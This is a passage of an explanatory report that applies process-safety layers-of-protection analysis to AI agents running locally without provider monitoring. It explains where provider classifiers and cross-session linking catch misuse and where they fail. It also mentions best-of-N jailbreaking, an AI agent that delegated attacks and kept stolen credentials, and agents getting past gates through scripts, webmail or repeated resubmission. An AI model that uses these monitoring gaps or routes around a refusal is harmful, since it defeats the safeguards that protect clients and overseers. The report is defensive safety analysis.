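# Independent Safety Layers for AI Agents That Run Without Outside Monitoring

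## Local agents and the basic ideas of process safety

A local agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with tools, on hardware that its user or the user's organisation controls. For example, a law office with a dozen lawyers might run one on its own server. The agent can open client files, search the office's e-mail and send messages from the lawyers' accounts. The server logs all this, but nobody outside the office may read the log because it is full of client secrets, so the agent runs without outside monitoring. Outside monitoring is review of an agent's inputs, reasoning or actions by someone other than the person or organisation running it, usually the company that provides the model. If the agent is about to e-mail a confidential memorandum to the opposing side, only a safeguard already in place at the office can stop it.

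Engineers who make and store chemicals and fuels also have to judge how far they can trust a set of safeguards to stop an accident when nobody may be there in time to step in. Their field, process safety, has methods for making rough numerical estimates of this. Those methods partly apply to software agents.

### From model output to effect

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. The model only produces text. The program sends it the lawyer's request and a list of tools (read a file, search the mailbox, send a message). The model returns either prose or a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and fills in details such as the address and attachment for a message. The program carries out the call with the office's own passwords and permissions, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again for the next step. Answering one letter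 from the other side might take thirty rounds.

A wrong address in a tool call has no effect until the program executes the call. The step between call and execution is therefore a natural place for a safeguard, since a block there stops the action whatever went on inside the model. Two kinds of safeguard fit there. A rule gate is a fixed program that allows or blocks an action without consulting an AI model. A model judge is an AI model that reads the proposed action and decides whether it may proceed. But if one of the tools lets the agent run any command, a single call can have dozens of effects, and a gate that checks only tool names will miss nearly all of them.

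### Why an office runs its own agent

Confidentiality is the main reason to run an agent locally. *Can Small-Firm Lawyers Use AI Without Compromising Client Confidentiality?* (Diab, 2026) describes lawyers at small firms who find ChatGPT and Claude useful and fairly cheap but do not know whether they may upload client documents. A February 2026 ruling gave them some reason for concern. *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026), by the law firm O'Melveny, reports that Judge Jed Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege, which keeps lawyer-client communications out of evidence, did not cover a defendant's exchanges with the consumer version of Claude, because they were not confidential.

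The ruling is narrow. The defendant was not a lawyer and used a public tool that disclaimed any expectation of privacy, and DLA Piper's *Are AI-generated documents protected from discovery* (2026) reads the decision as limited to those facts. A lawyer with a business contract and a provider's promise of secrecy is in a different position, but an office that never sends its files outside does not need to rely on that distinction.

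Meanwhile, professional bodies are writing rules. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include a separate guideline on confidentiality. The Florida Bar is addressing what agents do as well as what they read. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reports on a proposed opinion under which agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. An office that uses a local agent has to enforce such a rule itself.

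The Hong Kong firm Shum Wong & Co. has built something close to the imagined office. According to *Anchored in Data Sovereignty, the Engagement Enables the Legal Sector* (2026), a press release from the vendor, Ridger, the firm now runs a language model and legal agents on its own premises, connected to its e-mail, documents and calendar. Ridger cites legal privilege and the laws on moving personal data across borders as reasons for this setup. It adds that the firm is no longer exposed to an outside provider's outages, model changes or shifts in strategy. Ridger has a commercial interest in stressing these points, but they are all plausible. It also promises "comprehensive audit trails", which also stay inside the firm.

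Perplexity's agent, Computer, is only partly local. *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026) describes how, since September 2026, it can split a task between large models in the cloud and a small one on the user's Mac. A classifier on the Mac scans for names, account numbers and other secrets before anything is sent out, and the user decides whether flagged material stays local. In one demonstration, a lawyer updated a brief using privileged files on the Mac while a cloud agent looked up public case law. Perplexity charges nothing for text the Mac generates, which is the simplest cost argument for local models. Only the part on the Mac counts as a local agent, and the cloud model still plans the job. The classifier is also one more safeguard that can miss sensitive material.

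An office that wants to run the whole agent in-house needs an open-weight model, one whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these models trail the best closed models on public sale. It takes an open model's score on a combined index of benchmarks and counts the days since a public closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it had widened by a day every day since. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026.

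Few law offices could run Kimi K3.1 Pro, though. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives the model's size as 3 trillion parameters. Even when compressed to half a byte each, as is common, the parameters take up 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary office machine has. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on a single gaming graphics card matched the frontier of six to twelve months before. It cautioned that the lag in real work may be longer, because makers often tune small models to particular benchmarks. Either way, the office gets an agent that can work through a long task alone. The office cannot rely on the agent being too weak to do damage, and sending a file to the wrong person takes little capability.

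### A tank that can overflow

A petrol storage tank illustrates the standard ideas of process safety. Petrol flows in from a pipeline, and the tank overflows if nothing stops it. The ordinary control system reads a level gauge and closes the inlet valve when the tank is full. If the level keeps rising, an alarm sounds in the control room and an operator has some minutes to close a valve by hand. A separate shut-off, with its own sensor, logic unit and valve, is used only to stop the flow if the petrol reaches a still higher level. A wall around the tank, called a bund, holds whatever spills. The bund limits the consequences of an overflow rather than preventing one, and it does not protect against vapour, which exploded at the Buncefield depot in England.

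If the gauge sticks at half full, the control system keeps the inlet open and the petrol keeps rising. The stuck gauge is the initiating event, the fault or action that would cause harm if no safeguard stopped it. It places a demand on the alarm. A demand is any occasion on which a safeguard has to act. If the operator does not respond to the alarm, the next demand is on the shut-off. Each safeguard in the sequence is a protection layer. When the shut-off works, it leaves the tank in a safe state, the condition in which a system does no harm after a safeguard has acted. A tank's safe state is easy to identify: the inlet is closed and the petrol has stopped rising.

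A layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it does not work when needed, so a PFD of 0.01 means one failure in a hundred demands. Engineers often forget that this figure has to cover everything the layer depends on. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) gives the example of pressure relief valves. Studies at several companies put the PFD of the relief valve itself at 0.001 to 0.02. But a relief valve often has a block valve next to it, which crews close to isolate it for maintenance. The chance that somebody had left the block valve shut, despite a tag marking it as sealed open, was about 0.01 to 0.04, so this mistake could add more to the layer's PFD than faults in the relief valve. The committee that wrote the industry's guidance therefore set the PFD of a relief valve with a block valve at 0.1 until a site proves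 that its own is lower.

International standards grade automatic functions like the shut-off by how dependable they must be, using four safety integrity levels (SIL). SIL 1 is the least demanding and SIL 4 the most, and each step up cuts the permitted PFD tenfold. The level applies to the complete function from sensor to valve, so a piece of software has no SIL by itself. Because a shut-off may stand idle for years, a fault in it can stay hidden until it is needed. Crews therefore run proof tests, which are planned checks that a safeguard still works, for instance by lifting the sensor's float and watching whether the valve closes.

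Multiple layers add little protection if they fail together. If the alarm uses the same gauge as the control system and that gauge sticks, the inlet stays open and the alarm stays silent. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats two or more safeguards at once. The shared part can be much less obvious than a gauge, such as a power supply or a technician who calibrated every sensor wrongly. A work team can also be a shared part, so Bridges and colleagues do not let an analyst credit the same team twice in one scenario, even if two different members would act.

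Much of this vocabulary applies directly to the law office. The initiating event might be a wrong address in a tool call, or a hidden instruction in an incoming e-mail that the agent obeys. The call is a demand on the rule gate and, if the gate lets it through, on the model judge or on a lawyer who has to click "approve". A software safeguard's miss rate, the share of dangerous actions it lets through, corresponds to the PFD. Backups work rather like a bund when files are deleted, but they don't help when a file is leaked.

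Other parts of the analogy fit badly. An agent refused by one tool may try another, since getting round obstacles is a good part of what makes it useful, whereas petrol stopped by a closed valve stays where it is. Rust makes valves stick more or less at random, but a fixed program fails in the same way every time it gets the same input, so its miss rate depends on which inputs it receives and whether someone is choosing them deliberately. The safe state is also less clear. Blocking an e-mail is safe if it contained a leak but less so if it was a court filing due at midnight, and the server cannot recall a message once it has gone out.

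### Layers of protection analysis

Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) turns these ideas into a calculation. It multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the PFD of each layer and compares the result with a target. LOPA came out of the chemical industry in the 1990s. *Applying LOPA in Practice* (2014), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), traces an early version to a 1993 guideline from the institute's Center for Chemical Process Safety. *LOPA* (2019), a conference abstract, credits Art Dowell of Rohm & Haas and William Bridges of ARCO Chemical with introducing the method in the mid-1990s. Both accounts can be right, because several companies were developing their own versions.

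According to Bridges and colleagues, companies wanted the method partly to show that their plants already had enough safeguards. Some early standards for automatic shutdowns would have required a minimum SIL for a given consequence with little regard for a plant's other protections. Participants at a workshop in October 1997 decided that the method needed a textbook, which appeared in 2001. Engineers have probably carried out several million of these analyses since, and the method's originators criticize at length how people do them.

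LOPA sits between the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and methods such as fault trees and full quantitative analysis. In a HAZOP, a team goes through a plant section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to flow, temperature, pressure and level. "More level" in the tank leads to the overflow. The same words work well on an e-mail tool, where the failures include no message, more recipients, or an attachment other than the intended one. The team then ranks each scenario by judgement, and Kazarians and Busby (2018) point out in *Use of Simplified Risk Assessment Methodology in the Process Industry* that similar scenarios can receive quite different rankings. Fault trees and full quantitative analysis follow combinations of failures in detail, but take a great deal of time and labour.

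LOPA uses order-of-magnitude estimates and considers one cause and one consequence at a time. It cannot find hazards that nobody has listed, so it needs a HAZOP or similar study first. Its originators expected engineers to want it for perhaps 1 to 5 percent of the scenarios a hazard study identifies. LOPA also does not work for layers that depend on one another, for which Bridges and colleagues recommend event trees or fault trees. This is a serious restriction for an agent whose safeguards all run on one server, perhaps on one model.

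A safeguard counts in the calculation only if it is an independent protection layer. AIChE lists seven attributes of such a layer, up from three in the original textbook, and they mostly concern whether it works, is independent and can be checked. To work, it must be able to stop the scenario by itself before the system reaches an unsafe state, so an alert that arrives a minute after the agent has sent an e-mail does not qualify. To be independent, it must work regardless of what caused the event and what the other layers do, which rules out a gate whose settings the agent can edit. Somebody must also be able to test the layer and keep records that others can audit.

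Privacy interferes most with checking that the gate works. A law office can build a good gate and put it on a separate machine without showing anyone a client file. But the natural evidence that the gate works is the log of what the agent tried and how the gate responded, and outsiders may not read that log. Even chemical plants, where an auditor can have a valve pulled out and tested, are poor at this kind of checking. Bridges and colleagues call validation and auditing "a huge problem". They think a company should report 20 to 100 near misses for every actual loss, and they estimate that the industry reports about 2. In the law office, the only people who could report a near miss would also have to explain it to the client.

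## What provider monitoring does and what privacy takes away

If the law office rented its model from a provider instead of running its own, the provider would receive the files and messages the agent read and see each tool call before the office's server carried it out. An office that runs a local agent gives up the monitoring this makes possible. That loss has been easier to judge since 2026, when the two leading American providers argued in public over how much of their customers' traffic they need to keep.

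### What a provider can do with the traffic

Providers screen each incoming request with a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories. If the classifier marks a request as an attempt to write malware, for example, the provider can refuse it or cut the response short. By the standards of process safety, this is a promising place for a protection layer because a refusal takes effect before any tool call reaches the office, and the classifier runs on machines that the agent cannot touch.

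Providers can also compare requests over weeks and across accounts, and some attacks are hard to spot any other way. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters another example, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one about remote access and what security tools can detect. Either conversation alone could come from an honest security consultant. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real operation against roughly 50 organisations, in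 which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

Once a provider recognises an attack, it can suspend the account and update its classifiers so that a trick tried on one customer stops working on all of them. A small office with its own rule gate doesn't see attacks on others, so it can't learn from them.

An analyst would give these functions very different credit in a layers of protection analysis. Screening can act in time to prevent the first harmful action, but linking usually can't, because the pattern appears only after several requests have had their effects. Linking may well prevent later harmful actions. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's announcements give a miss rate for any of these functions, so the analyst would have no figure for the calculation.

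Anthropic's list of what it monitors for consists of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. A confidential memorandum sent by mistake to the opposing side looks like ordinary office correspondence, and the provider does not know who is on which side of the case. The office therefore loses almost no protection against that mistake by running its own agent. It loses more protection against a hidden instruction in an e-mail that makes the agent break into other machines, because a provider's monitoring might catch that.

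### The dispute over retention

Under zero data retention, a provider promises not to keep prompts or responses after it has processed a request. The provider can still screen each request, but it cannot link requests because it has no earlier ones to compare. Until June 2026, business customers with sensitive data could get these terms for Anthropic's best generally available models.

That month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards. From 9 June, Anthropic required customers of either to accept 30-day retention of prompts and outputs on every platform. Customers who wanted zero retention could stay with older models. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

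Under the June rule, either Anthropic or the cloud company through which the customer used Claude held the data. Eligible organisations could add their own encryption keys. Automated systems reviewed the data, and by default no Anthropic employee could read it. If a conversation was flagged, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. The data was deleted after 30 days unless it had been flagged or there was a legal duty to keep it.

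AWS, Amazon's cloud business, changed its data arrangements over the summer. At first, it required customers who wanted Fable 5 to turn on a setting called "provider_data_share", which let AWS pass their data to the model's maker. For Fable 5.1, released at the end of August, AWS kept the data and did the human review within its own boundary, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, Amazon's launch announcement as reposted by HKU SPACE, a Hong Kong college.

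In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic wrote that its decision to retain data would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could harm its business, especially if competitors did not follow. It still considered retention essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

A week later, on 19 August, OpenAI declined to follow. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed its Private Safety Processing system, in which automated checks analyze related interactions together while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the content on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the checks find something, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert and decides whether to act against the account. The customer gets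 the full alert, investigates it, and may share content with OpenAI to appeal. OpenAI's staff cannot open even flagged content, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report them.

The preview does not explain how a program can read content that the company running it cannot. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds private infrastructure, covers some likely components in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*: encryption, confidential computing (processing data in a sealed part of a computer that its operator cannot look into) and remote attestation (proof of which program a distant machine is running). The talk also covers problems with these designs, including appeals, incidents and software updates. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*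 points out that, until OpenAI publishes the details, nobody outside the company can check the central claim that the system finds patterns while no employee reads the text.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September, describes a scheme developed with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Customers can keep the activity data in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that traffic, of unspecified length. The customer's own staff review any flags, so no Anthropic employee has to. Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options. Anthropic doesn't charge for them, but the cloud company bills for the storage.

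The two schemes are similar and differ mainly in who is alerted. OpenAI itself receives a short signal and can suspend an account based on it. Anthropic stresses that flags go directly to the customer, but does not make clear what Anthropic itself learns.

### What has happened since

*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards reached public beta in late November. Each alert is now a "Safety Case", a file that contains no prompts or responses. Customers' security teams can fetch the file from their own storage or feed it into their existing alarm systems. The scheme is available through Anthropic, Amazon and Google, and support for Microsoft's cloud is still to come. Pogorelec writes that on Amazon Bedrock and in deployments that Google manages, the cloud company runs the checks instead of Anthropic, and the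 data never leave the cloud company's environment.

OpenAI had promised to begin its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Neither seems to have happened publicly by early December, although the company may have done both privately for selected customers.

While Anthropic built its new system, it offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1, and later on 5.2, for their internal business applications. On AWS this offer runs to 31 December 2026. So for some months Anthropic has let some large customers use its most capable public models without the linking it had called essential in August. This is easier to defend because big banks are unlikely to be attackers themselves. But a thief using a bank's credentials looks like the bank, and Anthropic had said that such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring the traffic for unusual behaviour.

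### Which side was right

Both companies agree that some misuse is visible only across many sessions, and their examples make this plausible. But the announcements don't include a count of the attacks that a provider caught by linking sessions and would otherwise have missed. Anthropic's original arrangement had two further advantages. A trained reviewer who could read the conversation could tell a real attack from a false alarm. The provider also held the evidence, so it didn't have to rely on customers to report themselves, whereas an alert that goes only to the customer is useless if the customer is the attacker.

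But many customers cannot simply hand the content over. Anthropic says their objections include strict rules on who may see privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. Giving another company access to data also means notifying clients and rewriting contracts. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms were unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data would break the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and other privacy rules. The Next Web calls retention by the provider only "awkward to sign off" under the GDPR, which is probably more accurate, because the regulation lets companies use outside processors under contract. For a lawyer, professional secrecy and promises to clients are likely to be harder obstacles than the GDPR.

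Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report on OpenAI's preview, that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something. For Gogia, the question is therefore how much raw content must be kept besides the signals, and where. By September both companies had chosen to keep it in the customer's storage. "Zero retention" in this sense means that the provider keeps nothing, while the customer stores a log that earlier arrangements would have discarded.

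Somebody must then act on the alerts, and under Anthropic's scheme that is the customer's job. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security managers that the alert queue "is now yours to staff". A large bank has people for this, but in an office of a dozen lawyers, the alert would probably go to whoever set up the agent. An analyst who followed the rule against crediting the same team twice would hesitate to count that person's review as another layer.

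Small offices may not get the choice. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the June rule still applies to subscribers without an enterprise contract, so a lawyer on an ordinary plan must accept 30 days of retention to use one of these models. The alternatives are an older model or a local one, so the rule may push some of the users with the fewest staff towards agents that no outsider monitors.

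### A military customer that has to use the cloud

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) explains why the company wants to host its own models when the Pentagon uses them in classified environments. OpenAI names three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. To enforce these limits, it runs the safety checks itself and deploys only through the cloud, not on edge devices (hardware at the point of use). This arrangement lets OpenAI run and update classifiers and "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearance also take part.

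The post is advocacy. The company published it on 28 February to defend a contested deal, and revised it two days later. The company seems too confident that the arrangement rules out forbidden uses, because a classifier checks the text of a request, which may reveal little about what an officer does with the answer. But the argument about hosting is sound. A provider that does not run the model cannot monitor it or change its safeguards. If the model ran on the customer's own hardware, the provider would have to rely on the contract and on whatever training it gave the model beforehand.

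The Pentagon also avoids the secrecy problem because the government has cleared the provider's staff to see classified material. Few others have this option. A law office could do something similar only by asking its clients for consent.

### Four degrees of isolation

How much of a provider's protection survives depends mostly on where the model runs and who keeps the record. The table distinguishes four arrangements.

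| Arrangement | Screening of each request | Linking over time | Suspension | Classifier updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, zero retention | Yes | No | Yes, for what single requests reveal | Yes |
| Hosted, customer-held logs | Yes | Yes, by automated systems | Yes, but the provider may know little about the case | Yes |
| The organisation's own hardware | Only with a classifier the organisation installs | Only if the organisation studies its own logs | No | Only if the organisation installs them |
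| Offline or on a personal device | Only with a classifier the owner installs | Only if the owner studies the logs | No | By hand if offline, otherwise at the owner's choice |

A provider that hosts a model with zero retention has no record of past traffic but can still do nearly all its other monitoring. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to all traffic under its temporary zero-retention offer. If the customer keeps the logs, past traffic can be reviewed, but the customer has to do most of the investigating. In both arrangements, the host may be a cloud company instead of the model's maker. Microsoft, for instance, checks data from the OpenAI models on its Azure service for violations of its terms and does not make the prompts available to OpenAI.

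An organisation that runs the model on its own hardware loses all of the provider's live safeguards. It can install a classifier, but its own staff then have to configure it, update it and leave it switched on. The model still has the refusal training its maker gave it, but this protection is weaker than it looks. Anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away, and they mainly concern dangerous requests, so they would not stop the model from sending a harmless-looking letter to the wrong person. As long as the server is online, outside services such as a bank or an e-mail provider can still refuse the agent's requests.

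The last row of the table covers two different situations, an offline machine and an online laptop. An offline machine gets no updates unless somebody carries them in, and nobody can shut the agent down remotely, but the agent cannot send anything out either. This protects against the misaddressed memorandum better than any classifier. An agent on an online laptop can use every account its owner is logged into. Often the owner who set the task is also the only person who can check the result, and may be asleep while the agent works. Perplexity's partly local Computer falls between these categories because its provider can see the plan and the cloud work, but not what the small model does with the files on the Mac.

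## A protection-layer calculation for a local agent

An office that runs its own agent has to supply its own safeguards and judge whether they are enough. It can make a rough estimate using layers of protection analysis, which takes a few multiplications. The hard part is deciding which safeguards can be counted and finding numbers for them.

### The steps and the formula

AIChE sets out the steps. The analyst chooses a consequence bad enough to be worth the trouble, picks one scenario that leads to it, and estimates how often the initiating event happens. The analyst then lists the independent protection layers, gives each a PFD, and multiplies:

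*event frequency = initiating frequency × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …*

If the result is above the target, the office needs another layer or a better one, and the analyst repeats the calculation with the change.

The initiating frequency is a rate, such as ten a year, and each PFD is a fraction, so their product is also a rate. Engineers often use the reciprocal of the PFD, called the risk reduction factor, so a layer with a PFD of 0.01 has a factor of 100. Primatech's *Layers of Protection Analysis*, a guide from an American safety consultancy, warns that the multiplication is valid only if the events in the chain are independent.

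Primatech also allows factors for circumstances that have to hold before harm can follow, such as the chance that something ignites the vapour from a petrol leak. For a client file sent to a stranger, the factor is best left at 1, because the secret has left the office even if the stranger deletes the file unread. The analyst must also avoid counting the same circumstance twice. Primatech's example is a pump that runs four hours a day. If its failure rate comes from records of that same pump, the rate already reflects the four hours, and the analyst must not divide it by six. The same applies to a failure rate taken from the records of an agent that works only at night.

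### How a safeguard sees, decides and acts

An automatic shut-off on a tank has a sensor, a logic unit and a final element, usually a valve, and the PFD has to cover all three. For an agent, the sensor is whatever reads the proposed action, the logic unit is the rule or model that decides whether to allow it, and the final element is the program that can block it.

A gate's sensor and its means of blocking an action can fail as badly as its logic, though people who build gates for agents tend to think mostly about the logic. A gate that reads a tool call receives only an address and a file name, so if the agent has saved the confidential memorandum as "invoice.pdf", the gate will treat it as an invoice. A gate that relies on the agent to describe what it is about to send has no sensor of its own. Even if the gate refuses the call, the agent may send the same file through a script or a webmail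 page that the gate does not control.

*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) addresses this problem for agents that operate laboratory instruments. It recommends treating the agent as a fallible operator, because the model may misread or misapply the limits in its prompt. Every requested action should pass through controls that do not depend on the model's behaviour, and a request outside the permitted range should fail before it reaches the hardware. Scripts supplied to the agent should go through the same controlled interface. The paper also recommends a common lock on every route that can change the instrument's state, preferably at the closest point that agents, human operators and scripts all share. In the law office, that point is the mail server, provided the office blocks other outgoing routes.

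The safeguard also has to finish within what IEC 61511, the process industries' standard for automatic safety functions, calls the process safety time. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) explains this as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does nothing. A filling tank may allow minutes, but an e-mail tool allows perhaps a fraction of a second, which is enough for a rule gate but too short for a person to react. The office can create more time by having the server hold each outgoing message until somebody confirms it.

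Adding a protection layer does not help if it reacts too slowly. *IS/IEC 61511-2* (2003), an Indian reprint of the guidance to the standard's first edition, gives the example of a vessel with a pressure sensor and a level sensor. The level sensor may not protect against overpressure, because the pressure may already be too high by the time it reacts. A nightly search of sent mail is also too slow, because the messages have already gone out.

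### A safe state for an unfinished task

India also reprinted the standard itself, word for word, as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003). The standard requires designers to define a safe state for every safety function. Defining one is harder for an agent than for a tank because an agent may be halfway through a task when the gate stops it. Suppose the agent is replacing an outdated contract in a shared folder, and the gate blocks the upload of the new version after the agent has deleted the old one. This prevents one kind of harm but leaves the client with no contract to look at.

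The guidance says that if reaching the safe state takes several steps, the designers should specify their order. For the contract, this could mean uploading the new version before deleting the old one, so the agent can stop at any point without loss. If this order is impossible, the gate needs a way to restore the earlier state, and someone has to test that too.

Under the standard, designers should also look for states that are safe alone but dangerous together. For example, the mail server might hold back a court filing because the address looks wrong, which is reasonable. The agent's message telling the lawyer about the hold quotes the filing, so the server holds that back too, and nobody learns of the problem until the deadline has passed.

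A full shutdown is often unnecessary. On its podcast about the standard, the safety consultancy Kenexis describes furnaces that heat liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst. Putting out the flame removes the danger, but relighting the furnace is slow and can spoil production. Many operators therefore have the control system turn the burner down to a minimum flame first, and keep the full shutdown in reserve. An agent could have a similar mode in which it can read and draft but cannot send, delete or pay. Under the standard, a system stays in its safe state by default until somebody resets it. For the agent, this means a refusal should hold until a person has looked at it, and the agent should not be able to lift it by trying again.

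### The law office in numbers

Suppose the office's agent e-mails 5,000 client files a year and picks a wrong address once in 500 sends, which makes ten attempted leaks a year. The mail server sends client files only to recipients on an approved list, which the agent cannot edit, but one wrong address in a hundred is on that list. A second person, who did not set the task, must confirm each message and overlooks one wrong address in ten. The office can tolerate one leaked file in a hundred years. All these numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

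*10 a year × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year*

The result equals the target, so the office passes with no margin. Without safeguards, it would leak ten files a year, so it needs a thousandfold reduction. The list reduces leaks by a factor of 100, and the second person reduces them by another factor of 10.

If the whole office shares a single list, far more than one wrong address in a hundred might get through, because an agent that confuses two recipients will often confuse two people it writes to regularly, and those people are on the list. Opposing lawyers, for example, are on it because the office has to send them letters. The 0.01 is more plausible if each case has its own list and the server can tell which case a file belongs to.

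The figure assumed for the second person is the same as the usual maximum in process safety. *IS/IEC 61511-2* allows a factor of up to 10 for an operator who responds to an alarm, provided the required response is written down, the operator has been trained, and there is enough time to act. According to Primatech, the second edition calls for a formal study of human error before anyone claims a higher factor. The office's second person would have to approve about 20 messages every working day, of which one in 500 has a wrong address. Staying attentive enough to catch nine out of ten wrong addresses would not be easy.

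The calculation also covers only one cause, which can understate the protection needed. In *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, Chambers (2020), a specialist at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, works through an imaginary petrol tank that can overflow in five ways, among them a stuck gauge, a wrongly opened valve and a miscalculation of the free space. Assessed separately, four of the causes each require an extra shut-off of SIL 1 and the fifth requires none. But any of the five can make the tank overflow, so their frequencies have to be added. The total is about 2.2 explosions in 100,000 years against a target of one in ten million years, so the tank needs a shut-off of SIL 2.

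The office's file can also reach the wrong person in several ways. A lawyer may type the wrong name into the instruction, the address book may be out of date, or an incoming e-mail may contain a hidden instruction to forward the file. If these causes together add one attempt a year and the safeguards work equally well against all of them, the total rises to 0.011 a year and the office misses its target. The safeguards are probably not equally effective, because the list is good at stopping a file going to an unknown address but does nothing if an attacker has taken over an approved recipient's mailbox.

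### More than one demand a year

IEC 61511 grades a safety function on one of two scales, depending on how often it has to act. Primatech puts the dividing line at one demand a year. Functions at or below that rate are in low demand mode and have a limit on their average probability of failure on demand (PFD). Functions above it are in high demand mode and have a limit on dangerous failures per hour.

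| Safety integrity level | Low demand: average PFD | High demand: dangerous failures per hour | The hourly rate as one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

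Ten wrong addresses a year put the law office in high demand mode. With both safeguards, the calculated 0.01 leaks a year come to about 1.1 in a million per hour (a year has 8,760 hours), which is inside the SIL 1 band. The recipient list alone would let through 0.1 a year, or about 11 in a million per hour, which is just too often for SIL 1. Anyone who looked up the list's 0.01 chance of failure in the low demand column would wrongly place it at the good end of SIL 1, a full level too high.

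There are two scales because of how hardware fails. Suppose a shut-off valve sticks without warning once in 50 years on average, and a crew tests it every year. A stuck valve stays stuck for about half a year before a test reveals it, so the chance that the valve is stuck at any given moment is about 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. If a demand comes once in ten years, the valve fails to meet one about once every thousand years, which matches the LOPA formula.

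Suppose ten demands come every year. The formula gives 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 accidents a year, or one every ten years. But the valve sticks only once in 50 years, and the crew will repair it after the first accident, so accidents cannot happen more than about once in 50 years. When demands are frequent, the accident rate therefore depends on how often the valve breaks. *IS/IEC 61511-2* gives this as the reason for using the hourly scale, and warns engineers not to convert an hourly rate back into a PFD because they may specify too weak a function.

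Unlike the valve, the recipient list has gaps from the first day, and each wrong address either falls into one or is blocked. Ten wrong addresses a year are ten separate chances to hit a gap, so multiplying by ten is correct and the result has no ceiling. If the agent's workload doubles, so do the leaks. Repairing one gap after a leak leaves the others open.

The 0.01 is also an average over the wrong addresses that come up. For any one address, the list's miss rate is either 0 or 1. If the address book gives the wrong entry for a busy client and that entry is on the list, the list lets through every message meant for that client. A model judge may give different answers to the same question, so an agent that can resubmit a refused message has a better chance of getting it through. If each try had an independent 1 percent chance of success, 20 tries would give the agent an 18 percent chance.

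Software safeguards can also fail silently, as a valve can. A technician may switch the list off to clear a backlog and forget to switch it on again. Four days off in a year is about 1% of the time, which already accounts for the whole 0.01. A weekly test message to a forbidden address would catch this failure, but repeating the same message would never reveal a gap elsewhere in the list. According to a note to the SIL tables in the standard's first edition, engineers can judge many systematic failures, those built into a design, only qualitatively. Nearly all of a fixed program's misses are systematic, so evidence for a figure such as 0.01 has to come from a different kind of test.

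### What credit the agent's own caution deserves

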